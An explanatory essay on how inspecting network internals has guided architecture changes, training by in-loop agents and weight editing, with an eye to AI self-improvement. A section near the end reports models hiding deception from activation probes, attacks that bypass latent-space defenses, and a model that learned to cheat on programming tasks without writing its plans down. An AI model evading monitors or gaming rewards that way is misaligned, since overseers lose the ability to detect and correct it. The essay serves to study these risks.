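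Once ten heads handled retrieval, Bick and colleagues could also make the state eight times smaller with little loss. The final model needed a fifth to a sixth as much memory as comparable hybrids. They had only located a computation, the lowest level of understanding, but this was enough to tell them which parts to keep. Locating a computation had been a poor guide to where to edit facts, but it helped here because the aim was to preserve an ability while replacing everything around it. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) lists keeping ordinary attention at such heads as one way to convert a transformer.

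There is no sign yet that this has changed the large released hybrids. Zeng and colleagues name four of them. Three came out in 2025, and Qwen3.5 came out in the same month as the paper by Bick and colleagues. Laboratories may be using such findings in models whose designs they keep private.

A later paper, *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026), complicates the idea that attention retrieves information while the other layers only store a summary. Kale and colleagues gave twelve models two-step questions, such as where a ball is when the text says it belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. In the hybrids they examined closely, the state space or other recurrent layers carried the intermediate result, "Alice", to an attention layer, which used it to look up "garden". In some hybrids, recurrent layers after the last attention layer could also look up facts in their own memory.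 Kale and colleagues could not explain from architecture or training which hybrids would do this.

Zeng and colleagues found that linear layers also determine what attention looks for. They gave Qwen3.5-9B two prompts with the same list of pairs but different questions, and copied the output of one block of linear layers from the first prompt into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 97–99% of cases. A designer who treated these layers as passive storage might therefore remove something that retrieval needs. In the largest models, several blocks shared this role, and a 27-billion-weight model still answered every question without any of the blocks they had identified.

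Zeng and colleagues replaced a mechanism inside a trained model rather than designing a new one. They removed the two blocks that direct retrieval in a Granite model with 7 billion weights, which reduced its accuracy on the list task from nearly 100% to zero. They then inserted the corresponding block from Qwen3.5-9B in both places, with linear maps to translate between the two models' activations. Accuracy returned to 94% without any change to either model's weights, even though the two companies had trained the models separately and used different kinds of linear layer. An AI would need this sort of compatibility to improve itself by borrowing parts from other models. So far, the transplant has only restored an ability that Granite already had.

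## Model changes that followed from inspecting activations

H3's designers relied on other people's research into induction heads. In several other cases, researchers inspected a trained network themselves, noticed something odd, and changed the architecture to fix it. The best-known early case comes from image recognition.

### Resizing the filters of an image network

In 2012 a network now called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Networks of this kind slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds to a particular local pattern. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced a way to see these patterns in deeper layers. The method sets all but one of a layer's activations to zero, then runs the network's operations backwards to the pixels to show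 what in the image caused the remaining activation.

AlexNet's first two layers had visible faults. The first-layer filters responded mostly to very fine or very coarse patterns. The second layer contained false patterns because the first layer moved its filters four pixels at a time, and sampling an image this coarsely can make fine stripes look like broad ones. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and the step from four pixels to two. The patterns became cleaner, and the share of images whose correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

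Zeiler and Fergus made both changes at once, and their network also had denser connections in three later layers, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Halving the step also quadruples the number of positions where each filter is applied, so the first layer does about 1.6 times as many multiplications even with smaller filters. They then reduced the error to 16.0% just by enlarging three middle layers.

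The change lasted for a while. ResNet, a widely used image network from 2015, also starts with 7 × 7 filters and a step of two. But many vision transformers cut the image into separate patches 16 pixels wide, which is much coarser than anything in AlexNet.

### Why attention heads need somewhere to put their weight

The most productive oddity in language models concerns attention. A head turns its relevance scores into weights with a function called softmax:

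weight of token i = e^(score i) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + … + e^(score N))

The attention weights always add up to 1, whatever the scores are. If a head gives each of 100 tokens a score of −10, each token still gets a weight of 0.01. A head that attends to earlier occurrences of the current word has nothing useful to contribute when there are none, but it still outputs a weighted mixture of information from the tokens.

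Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, plotted the attention in Llama-2-7B and found that, beyond the first two layers, attention heads put a lot of weight on the first token, whatever it was. They called such tokens attention sinks. Attending to a sink does little harm if the head copies almost no information from it. The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it.

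Evan Miller had proposed a simple remedy in 2023, which adds 1 to the denominator:

weight of token i = e^(score i) / (1 + e^(score 1) + … + e^(score N))

With 100 scores of −10, the attention weights now add up to about 0.5%, so the head adds almost nothing to the output. When one token scores 10, its exponential is about 22,000, so the extra 1 in the denominator barely changes the weights.

Softmax seems to be an important part of the cause. In Xiangming Gu's *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), models of up to 1 billion parameters developed no sinks when their attention weights didn't have to add up to a fixed total. The details differ between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) shows that zeroing the constants added when a head computes what to look for is enough to shrink GPT-2's sink drastically.

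Sinks may also be useful. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a theory that sinks keep the tokens' vectors from mixing so much that they all look alike. It also cites evidence that clipping the extreme activations that accompany sinks makes a model worse unless something else takes over their function. Deleting a sink without knowing what it does would therefore probably damage the network.

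### Streaming over long texts

Sinks first mattered in practice for long conversations. A transformer's memory use grows with the text. Keeping only the vectors for the most recent tokens would limit this growth, but models fail as soon as the vectors for the first tokens are dropped. If the first token holds 90% of a head's weight, dropping it makes every other weight ten times larger.

Xiao and colleagues measured how much dropping the earliest tokens hurt Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. When the model kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity was 5,158. When it kept the first four and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content.

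Their method, StreamingLLM, therefore always keeps the first four tokens. It needs no training, and it kept models from four families stable over 4 million tokens. It was also up to 22 times as fast as the main alternative, recomputing the recent window for each new token. The model still can't use text it has dropped. The MIT HAN Lab, which developed the method, says widely used software from Hugging Face and NVIDIA now includes it. Inspecting activations led quickly to a lasting fix, but one that preserves abilities the model already had.

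Xiao and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem during training, using three models with 160 million parameters each. The ordinary model needed at least two initial tokens kept to reach its best perplexity of 18.05. The model with Miller's extra 1 still depended on initial tokens, and with only one kept it scored 19.90, worse than the ordinary model's 18.49. The third model was trained with the same learned token at the start of every text, to serve only as a sink. It scored 18.01 with just that token kept, and it did about as well as the ordinary model on standard benchmarks.

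### Trouble with low-precision numbers

Sinks also make models harder to compress. To save memory and time, engineers often store activations as 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 values. If the activations range from −735 to 735, those values are about 5.8 apart, and any activation between −2.9 and 2.9 is rounded to zero.

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) investigated why transformers produce extreme activations. They examined BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that over 97% of the extremes in the layers they studied occurred at punctuation marks and the tokens that separate passages. An attention head associated with the extremes put nearly all its weight on those same tokens and copied almost nothing from them, so it barely changed the text's representation.

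They proposed this explanation. To do nothing, a head has to give almost no weight to informative tokens. Softmax allows this only if the gap between scores is large (for one weight to be a million times another, their scores must differ by about 14). A normalisation step shrinks large activations before they reach the head, so the previous feed-forward network has to produce enormous ones to create that gap. Because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, training keeps pushing the activations higher.

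The explanation suggested two remedies. One, clipped softmax, stretches the weights slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1, so that a weight can be exactly zero. The other gives each head a gate:

output of head = gate × (weighted mixture from attention)

The network computes the gate, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. A gate near 0 switches the head off without extreme scores.

With 8-bit numbers, the gate reduced BERT's perplexity from 1,294 to 4.65, close to the original model's 4.49 at full precision. Clipped softmax did slightly better on BERT but made a small version of Meta's OPT model worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. At full precision, the gate's effects were small and inconsistent. It lowered OPT's perplexity from 15.84 to 15.55 at 125 million parameters but raised it from 12.13 to 12.21 at 1.3 billion. Their analysis correctly showed how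 to make models easier to compress, but there was little evidence that the same change would make them more capable.

### Learned sinks in OpenAI's open models

In August 2025 OpenAI released two models with open weights, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned version of Miller's idea. Each head has its own number b, which training sets:

weight of token i = e^(score i) / (e^b + e^(score 1) + … + e^(score N))

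Setting b to 0 gives Miller's formula. OpenAI explains that the extra term lets a head attend to no tokens, and cites both Miller and the work on attention sinks. Su and colleagues report that MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, has a similar term.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this change is equivalent to a gate. If Z is the sum of the exponentials of the scores, then

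e^(score i) / (e^b + Z) = (e^(score i) / Z) × (Z / (e^b + Z))

The first factor on the right is the ordinary softmax weight. The second factor is the same for every token and lies between 0 and 1, so it works as a gate that closes when all the scores are low. The gate in *Quantizable Transformers* is more flexible, because the network can learn to close it even when some scores are high.

OpenAI's account of the architecture doesn't compare it with a model that lacks the term. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) mentions reports that the term made training more stable, but without a published comparison, outsiders can't tell by how much. The term may also solve only part of the problem, since *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the models still produce extreme activations at the first token. Ordinary heads can use a sink to add a constant to their output, but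 OpenAI's term adds nothing, so the network may still need the first token for that purpose.

### A gate found by search

Two years after the work on BERT, *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen project, showed that gates can make large models more capable. The team compared more than 30 variants, most of them in a model with 15 billion parameters. They tried gates in five places, and varied whether the gates multiplied or added and whether heads shared them. The best variant multiplied each head's output, as Bondarenko's did, and lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. A simpler version with one gate per head added 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.79, while adding 400 million parameters without gates reached 5.96.

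Qiu and colleagues found the gate through this comparison before explaining why it worked. They had become interested in gates after taking apart an earlier design and finding that it kept most of its advantage when its gate only scaled the output. After finding the best position, they noticed that the gate values there were mostly close to zero. They guessed that this would reduce attention sinks, and found that the average attention weight on the first token had fallen from 46.7% to 4.8%.

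Their own measurements show that removing the sink can't be the main reason for the gain:

| Variant | Perplexity (lower is better) | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| **No gate** | 6.03 | 46.7% |
| **Best gate** | 5.76 | 4.8% |
| **Same gate values for all heads** | 5.80 | 30.1% |
| **Gate on the information each token offers** | 5.82 | 29.7% |
| **Gate that can close only halfway** | 5.90 | 45.1% |

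The gate with shared values achieved about 85% of the improvement while leaving much of the sink in place. The half-closing gate achieved nearly half of it with the sink almost intact. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to non-linearity. Without a gate, two of a head's weight matrices act one right after the other, so they can do no more than a single matrix could. A gate between them lets the head compute more complicated functions.

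The gate also kept training from failing in one long run at a high learning rate. When the researchers extended a model's context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long texts and the ordinary one scored 31.7. Within 32,000 tokens, the two scored almost the same, so the sink seems to do little harm at lengths the model has trained on. Perplexity improved less in a model of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, falling from 6.18 to 6.13.

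According to Su and colleagues, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 both use the gate. Inspection and search therefore led to nearly the same design. Inspection did so first, but the Qwen team's large comparison showed how valuable the gate was and where to put it. Su and colleagues add that gates and learned sinks generally require training a model from scratch, which makes them less useful to an AI trying to upgrade its existing network.

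### Registers in vision transformers

Vision transformers, which treat each patch of an image as a token, also develop sinks. Bondarenko and colleagues saw heads put most of their weight on uninformative background patches. In the same year Timothée Darcet and colleagues found, as Qiu and colleagues put it, that some redundant tokens acted as "registers". The network stored other information in patches whose content it didn't need, which made its representation of those parts of the image worse.

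To remedy this, Darcet added a few learned tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The network then uses the registers instead of the background patches. The attention maps became much cleaner, and the models improved on tasks that depend on describing every patch well, such as labelling each pixel. Gains in classifying whole images were small. Meta kept registers in DINOv3, its large image model of 2025. The extra token that Xiao and colleagues added to language models works in much the same way, though its main benefit was for streaming.

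In 2025 Nick Jiang and colleagues got results comparable to those of trained registers without retraining the model. They traced the extreme activations to a small number of neurons and, while the model ran, moved those activations onto an extra token that had not been part of training. This comes closer to self-editing than the other cases, because the researchers used knowledge of particular neurons to improve a finished network. But they already knew from retrained models what the improvement should look like.

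### From absolute to relative positions

The relative position schemes that Potts credits to interpretability are still in use. Zhang and colleagues describe the rotary scheme as typical of modern language models, and OpenAI's open models use it.

It is less clear that anyone needed to look inside a network to think of them, because the failure of absolute positions on longer texts is visible from outside. The inventors of the rotary scheme started from a mathematical requirement, that the score for two tokens should depend on their distance and not on their absolute positions, and derived the rotation from it. Another scheme, ALiBi, simply subtracts a penalty from the score:

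adjusted score = score − (fixed slope × distance between the tokens)

Neither rotary embeddings nor ALiBi fully solved the problem of handling texts longer than those used in training. Xiao and colleagues cite findings that rotary models do badly on such texts, and their own tests showed that ALiBi models break down when the text is much longer. Developers now stretch the rotations to cover more text, as OpenAI did to reach 131,072 tokens. StreamingLLM also depends on relative positions. It numbers tokens by their place in memory, so if the model has kept tokens 0–3 and 6–8 of a text, it treats them as tokens 0–6. This keeps the distances between tokens within the range used in training.

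### How the cases compare

The table compares these cases with the state space models and their relatives. The first two columns show whether anyone inspected a trained network and whether that inspection suggested the change. The other two show whether a controlled comparison found a gain and whether the change lasted in large or widely used models.

| Change | Inspected? | Suggested the change? | Measured gain? | Lasted? |
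|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller filters and steps** | Yes | Yes | Yes, for several changes together | For some years |
| **Keeping the first tokens when streaming** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Learned term in softmax** | Yes | Yes | None published for OpenAI's models | Yes |
| **Gated attention** | Yes, in 2023 | Yes in 2023, but search in 2025 | Yes | Yes, in Qwen models |
| **Registers** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in image models |
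| **Relative positions** | Little | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| **H3** | Yes, in earlier work on induction heads | Partly | Yes | No |
| **Hyena** | Only through test tasks | Partly | Similar quality for less computation | Not in leading language models |
| **Based** | No, only its predecessors' errors | No | Yes, on recall | Not in leading language models |
| **Mamba** | Indirectly | Unclear | Yes, on recall over H3 and Hyena | Yes, in hybrids |
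| **Keeping ten retrieval heads** | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a small model | Too early to tell |

Only keeping the first tokens and adding registers get a clear yes in every column. Keeping the first tokens lets a language model continue working when it drops old text, while registers mainly help image models. The gate has the best evidence of making large language models better at predicting text, but it took a search to show this. Inspection has therefore suggested lasting improvements, but the record contains no case where it alone led to a large gain in a language model's general ability.

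Publication bias probably makes inspecting networks look more successful than it should. Suppose researchers inspect networks and think of 100 changes, of which 8 work. If they publish all 8 successes and only 5 of the 92 failures, readers will see a success rate of 62% when the true rate is 8%. Zeiler and Fergus write that they used their pictures to explore different architectures, but they don't list filter sizes that they tried and rejected. Secrecy has the opposite effect because it hides successes.

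The second column is the least reliable because it depends largely on what researchers say inspired them. A paper reads better if the insight comes before the experiment, and researchers may sincerely remember it in that order. Qiu and colleagues are unusually open about having searched first. If they had presented the same results in reverse, from the attention sink to the gate, their paper would look like one of the strongest cases for interpretability. The column may also understate the role of inspection, because an engineer who has spent years studying attention maps may try a good idea early in a search without remembering where it came from. Researchers could avoid both problems by writing down, before they train anything, what they saw in the network and how large an improvement they expect from the change.

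## Using a network's internal state to guide its training

Developers can look inside a network while it is training and use what they find to change the rest of the run. The network can then adapt to each change, so nobody has to foresee every side effect. The most ambitious attempt so far is doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), published in November. doubleAI is a startup founded by Amnon Shashua, who also founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It has a commercial interest in AI that rewrites code, and Constantin's *doubleAI’s Maxwell rewrites code as it runs to cut compute costs* (2026) describes one of its products.

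### An agent inside a training run

doubleAI put a coding agent inside the training process. The agent reads the network's internal state, works out what the network is failing to learn, and can change the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. Its main tool is the code layer, a short program that it inserts among the trained layers.

The agent uses a measure called the phantom gradient to decide where a code layer would help. According to 网易's *AI亲手改写Transformer架构！DeepSeek自我改造暴涨7分* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agent imagines an extra component after a given layer and calculates the direction in which its output would lower the loss fastest. This takes little extra computation because the backward pass already produces the gradients needed. In a 12-layer language model, after the agent had filtered out noise, the need for an extra component was clearest at layers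 2 and 4.

The agent then wrote dozens of small programs and used a single batch of text to score how well each one's output matched the demand at layer 2. It added the best program to the network behind a gate, g:

new running total = old running total + g × program's output

The gate g starts at 0, so the insertion changes nothing at first. Gradient descent then adjusts g along with the weights. In this case, it raised g to 0.58 within 100 steps.

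The score helps to predict whether the gate will open. For small values of g,

change in loss ≈ −g × sum over all tokens of (program's output · demanded push)

where the dot stands for a product that is large when two vectors point the same way. The better a program matches the demand, the more gradient descent gains by opening its gate. Without this measure, the agent would have to try out each program in training. Training 40 candidates for 100 steps each would take 4,000 steps, while the whole run lasted only 1,500.

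The phantom gradient therefore makes search much more efficient, but using it requires little understanding of the network. It shows where an addition would help and in which direction, but not what the existing layers do. The agent still has to write many programs and keep the one that scores best.

*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that one of the weight edits made by agents, Astra's fix for the looping Qwen model, amounts to steering along a fixed direction, and that the fix works better when a trained component sets the steering strength.

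### What the code layers did

The 12-layer model came from *nanochat*, a public project for training small language models. According to its documentation, a model about as capable as GPT-2 needs roughly 26 layers and costs about $48 to train, so this one was tiny. The agent inserted code three times, and the loss fell each time. 网易 reports that the code layers had saved about 15% of the training by the end. A control with scrambled code did no better than ordinary training, so the benefit came from what the programs computed. The saving also depends on how fast the programs run, because training would take as long as before if they made each step 18% slower.

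The strangest program, about 20 lines long, went into the last layer at step 1,000. As a model reads a text, it can compare each of its predictions with the token that really came next. The program calculates these errors, finds the 64 most similar earlier mistakes, and uses them to correct the current vector by a step of gradient descent. At the end of a network this doesn't need a backward pass, because the direction that lowers the loss has a simple formula:

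direction = output vector of the correct token − average output vector of all tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities

(The model uses a token's output vector to compute that token's score.) doubleAI calls such layers "alien". But the general idea is older than the transformer. Researchers had already used a technique called dynamic evaluation, which makes language models learn from the text they are processing.

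Another experiment tested whether it matters when a layer is added. The model could attend only to about the last 500 words, but had to recall values assigned to variables thousands of words earlier. The agent wrote a layer that could look them up. According to 网易, adding the layer partway through training gave a result 17 points better than including it from the start. Perhaps a new network has no useful representations for such a layer to work with, so it learns to ignore the layer. If the effect holds for larger models, changing a network during training could give better results than training the final design from scratch.

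The largest gain came on CLRS-Text, a collection of problems that require a model to carry out classical algorithms. An ordinary transformer solved problems of the sizes it had trained on but often failed on sizes in between, as if someone could sort lists of 8 and 12 items but not 10. Training it for twice as long didn't help. With code layers, accuracy on the in-between sizes rose from 33% to 79%. Across all 30 algorithms, accuracy rose from 55% to 84% after the agent added ten layers.

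Like Kokotajlo and colleagues, doubleAI argues for adding exact programs where gradient descent learns only shortcuts. This worked well on CLRS-Text, but that benchmark takes its algorithms from a standard textbook, so a coding agent already knows them. Claude likewise already knew the textbook controllers it installed in simulated vehicles. A developer could also generate training examples of the missing sizes, which would probably close much of the gap. Code layers would be more valuable where nobody can generate the missing examples, as long as the agent can still find the right rule.

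### A model that monitors itself

In the last experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model with 763 billion parameters, was both the agent and the model it worked on. It examined the activations in its deepest seven layers while it solved mathematics problems, and looked for patterns that came before mistakes. It then wrote a program that watches for these patterns and, when one appears, goes back and recomputes. With no change to the model's weights, accuracy on the 2026 problems from AIME and HMMT, two American contests for school students, rose from 64% to 71%.

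Other research makes it plausible that such warning signs exist. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which simple probes on particular layers could detect whether a model's answer was correct.

The detector needn't be very good to produce a gain of this size. Suppose it flags half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. If a second attempt succeeds on 45% of the flagged wrong answers and 80% of the flagged right ones, accuracy rises from 64% to about 71%:

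64 + (36 × 0.5 × 0.45) − (64 × 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 70.8

Test sets made from these contests usually have about 30 problems each, so seven points is only about four problems. A figure averaged over many attempts would be more reliable but would still cover a narrow range of mathematics.

### What an agent could do without looking inside

Recomputing can help even when no internal signal triggers it. To measure how much DeepSeek's internal signals contributed, researchers could give the model the same amount of recomputation at random moments, or whenever its output probabilities indicated uncertainty. If either method worked as well, reading the activations would have added nothing.

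The training experiments need a similar comparison. Scrambling the code tests whether the programs' content matters, and doubling the training time tests whether more ordinary training would be enough, but neither measures how much the agent gained from seeing the network's internals. A suitable control would give the same agent the same computing power and freedom to write layers, but show it only the loss and the problems the network got wrong. If this agent reached 75% on the in-between sizes of CLRS-Text, access to internals would account for only 4 of the 46 points gained, compared with 39 if it reached 40%.

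Access to a network's internal state can help show what the network has learned, though that is easier than improving it. Researchers trained models further on narrow subjects and asked agents to identify each subject. Agents that could see how the training had changed the models' activations did more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models.

### Internal signals as rewards

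Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but checking every factual claim in a long reply is much harder. A model's activations may contain information about whether a claim is likely to be true, and developers can turn that information into a reward.

Goodfire, the startup that argues most neurons are readable, used a model's internal state to guide its training in *Features as Rewards* (2026). Its researchers used probes to find claims that Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, had probably made up, and rewarded the model for correcting or withdrawing them. The trained model was 58% less likely to make things up, and its scores on standard benchmarks held up. Reading a probe also takes far less computation than having another model check each claim. But the training only taught the model to make better use of information it already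 had about which claims were reliable, and didn't give it new knowledge.

Internal signals can also help identify which parts of an attempt should get credit. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, every token in a successful solution gets the same credit, even if only a few steps mattered. Hu and colleagues describe attention heads that concentrate on the reasoning steps that most influence the final answer. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses attention patterns to find such steps and gives them more credit during training. It reports consistent gains on reasoning tasks. The reward still comes from the correct answer, and the attention patterns only affect how training distributes it.

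Another use of a model's internal state is to keep the model from settling too early on one way of solving problems. Developers usually measure variety by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several possible tokens. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99-to-1 choice has only 0.08 bits. In reinforcement learning, entropy often collapses, and the model then does worse on unfamiliar questions. Hu and colleagues describe a proposal to measure variety in the activations instead. With this measure, exploring new approaches and exploiting successful ones no longer seemed to conflict directly, so training might be able to encourage both.

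The survey also cites evidence that most of the reasoning gain from reinforcement learning comes from one dominant part of the weight change, and that this part moves along a nearly straight line. If that is generally true, developers could measure its direction early in training and skip ahead along it, saving computation without needing to know what the changed weights do.

### When training changes the signal

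A network under pressure to produce a good internal signal may learn to alter the signal without altering its behaviour. Suppose a probe detects deception by measuring how far an activation vector points in a direction w:

probe score = w · activation vector

If training penalises high scores, the network might stop deceiving. It might instead keep deceiving but represent the same information in another direction, which later layers can learn to read. Gradient descent will favour whichever solution is easier to reach.

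Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that there is a lot of room for such changes. They designed inputs that often cut the rate at which probes detected harmfulness from 100% to zero, while 90% of their attempts to get harmful answers still succeeded. Training has more freedom than these attacks because it can change the network itself, not just its inputs. OpenAI saw the same problem with written reasoning in 2025. When it penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat on programming tasks, the model learned to cheat without writing them down.

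Goodfire reduced this risk by taking its rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, which read the new model's answers. The model in training could change the copy's activations only through the text it wrote, though it might still learn phrases that mislead the copy. In repeated self-improvement, the frozen copy may also reject true claims that a more capable successor has worked out, so developers would have to replace it from time to time and check that the new signal was still accurate.

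The phantom gradient avoids much of this problem because it is the slope of the training loss itself. A code layer that follows it also lowers the loss.

### Choosing training data

Developers can also use internal signals to remove harmful examples before training, which puts less direct pressure on the signals. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers and can inherit unwanted traits along with abilities. In earlier work they cite, negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from one model to another even after researchers removed the documents that obviously displayed the trait.

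A model that judges documents by reading them has difficulty with the rest, so Rosser and colleagues use gradients. In general, gradients can reveal a document's effect because each document pushes the weights in a certain direction:

effect on the trait ≈ push from the document · push that strengthens the trait

Two documents may look equally harmless even though only one pushes a model towards a hidden trait. Rosser and colleagues used data from teacher models with and without such a trait to identify it, without knowing in advance what to look for. This makes training safer rather than more powerful, but developers could use the same approach to find examples that hold back an ability, as the robotics researchers did when they discarded two-thirds of their demonstrations.

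### How the gains compare with ordinary training

Saving 15% of a small training run with a phantom gradient is useful, but developers often save as much by other means. In 2025, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun cut the record time by 20% in three months, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes. One change was to use at most 2,048 tokens from any document. Before that, a single long document could supply about a quarter of the text in a training step.

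Agents that search without looking inside the network have made smaller gains on a speedrun that people had already tuned heavily. Prime Intellect let two agents carry out about 10,000 training runs. The better one cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930, but the agents struggled to come up with new ideas. The 15% saving is larger, but an ordinary training recipe leaves much more room for improvement than a record does. Running doubleAI's agent on a speedrun record would be a fairer comparison.

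For large models, ordinary training is still hard to match. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that another round of fine-tuning, with no change to the architecture, raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an earlier model in the same line, above the company's larger V4-Pro on independent tests. By comparison, the program that V4.1-Flash wrote for itself raised its score on two mathematics contests.

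## Whether editing would be faster than retraining

Once someone knows which weights to change, changing them takes almost no time. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* reports that Astra's fix for the looping Qwen model changed 131,072 weights. A computer can write that many numbers in a fraction of a second, while training a leading model can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But the other parts of an edit take longer than writing the weights.

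### What an edit costs

| Step | What it takes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| **Building tools to read the model** | Describing its neurons, features or circuits | Mostly once per model |
| **Finding the change** | Thinking and trial runs | For every attempt, including failed ones |
| **Applying it** | Writing new numbers into the weights file | For every edit |
| **Testing it** | Running the model on tasks that cover all its abilities | For every edit or batch of edits |

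Enough AI labour could quickly build the tools for reading a network. Finding a change that works takes longer because many attempts fail. Fan and colleagues let a model edit itself, and it kept an edit in only three of eight sessions.

Testing is the hardest step to speed up. An edit can have side effects on any ability, and Marasini and colleagues found that agents still cause severe collateral damage when they try to repair or compress large language models. Small gains are also hard to distinguish from luck. If an edit raises a model's score from 50% to 51.2%, it takes about 15,000 questions to show that the gain is probably real. About 1,500 are enough if the edit changes only 5% of the answers, because testers can compare answers to the same questions before and after. A laboratory would need such a test for every ability it cares about, and testing an agent on a day-long task takes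 a day.

### An illustrative comparison

In this invented example, retraining doubles some measure of capability every 90 days, and an edit takes three days, two to find and one to test. That leaves time for 30 edits per doubling, so to keep pace each edit must multiply capability by

2^(3/90) ≈ 1.023

This is a gain of about 2.3% after subtracting any harm to other abilities, and the AI has to achieve it with every edit. Thirty edits of 1% each would raise capability by only 35%, while thirty edits of 5% each would more than quadruple it. The 90-day period is plausible, since Chan and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024.

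The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Gain needed from each edit that works |
|---|---|
| **None** | 2.3% |
| **Each edit also costs 1% through side effects** | 3.4% before side effects |
| **Only three attempts in eight succeed** | 6.4% |
| **AIs find ten edits at once, and all ten work together** | 0.23% |
| **AIs find ten edits at once, but only three work together** | 0.8% |
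| **Testing takes two weeks** | 13% |
| **The AI thinks 50 times faster, but testing still takes a day** | 0.8% |
| **Retraining doubles capability every 45 days** | 4.7% |

Searching for many edits in parallel helps most, as long as the edits are compatible. Ten edits form 45 pairs, and the edits in any pair could interfere with each other. Lambert expects adding more agents to a problem to bring more repetition, so ten teams may not find ten different edits. A fixed testing time limits the benefit of faster thinking. An AI that thinks 50 times faster finishes edits only about three times as often if each edit still needs a day of testing.

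### Faster rivals than retraining

A laboratory can improve an existing model by fine-tuning it briefly instead of training a new one. This is quick and requires no understanding of the network, so it is harder for editing to beat than a three-month training run.

*WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared editing with retraining directly. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that read a trained network and compute new weights for it without gradient descent. One task was to make a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes more accurate on noisy or low-contrast pictures without harming its accuracy on clean ones. Claude and eight fine-tuning methods had the same 64 damaged and 64 clean pictures and the same number of tests. On noisy pictures, Claude's two programs achieved net gains of 10.5 and 17.6 percentage points, against 8.7 for the best fine-tuning method. On low-contrast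 pictures, they achieved 8.8 and 14.3 points, against 3.4.

Another experiment supports the argument that gradient descent can miss good solutions. In a smaller network, one of Claude's programs gained 31.8 points. Li and colleagues then used gradient descent on exactly the weights that the program had changed. It gained only 3.6 points when it started from the original values, but reached 33.4 when it started from the program's values. With so few examples, gradient descent could improve Claude's solution but not find it. With more data, 4,096 damaged pictures and as many clean ones, fine-tuning the whole network matched the program.

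Results from other networks are similar. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) found that agents' edits usually matched fine-tuning on the same examples, but the edited models did worse when the wording changed. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, language models repaired a small steering network in single sessions with few simulated drives. Gradient descent produced a more accurate controller but needed far more simulation.

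Editing has the greatest advantage over retraining when examples or tests are scarce. Laboratories can generate huge numbers of practice problems in mathematics and programming, which favours training. Good examples of research judgment are much scarcer, which makes it harder to train, but nobody knows how to edit the weights to improve it either.

### Whether an edit carries over to the next model

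An edit is less useful if a new model soon replaces the edited one. Copying the edit into the new model usually fails, because separately trained networks organise the same abilities differently. Even two networks that compute the same function can have their neurons in a different order, so copying an edit from neuron 17 in one to neuron 17 in the other could change an unrelated neuron.

Li and colleagues copied ten edits into other small image networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. On average, the copied edits changed accuracy by between −1.4 and 0.0 points. Rerunning the programs that had produced the edits worked much better. Each program measured the new network, computed a new edit and kept 83–110% of its original gain on average, without further help from Claude. One program changed neurons in blocks 2, 4 and 6 of the original network, but in blocks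 2, 3 and 6 of another. If this also works in large models, an AI could keep a library of these programs and rerun them on each new model. However, these networks had fewer than 4 million weights, and a new architecture might require new programs.

Copying can work between closely related models. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) takes the weight changes from fine-tuning one version of a model and adds them to another version:

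new fine-tuned model ≈ new base model + (old fine-tuned model − old base model)

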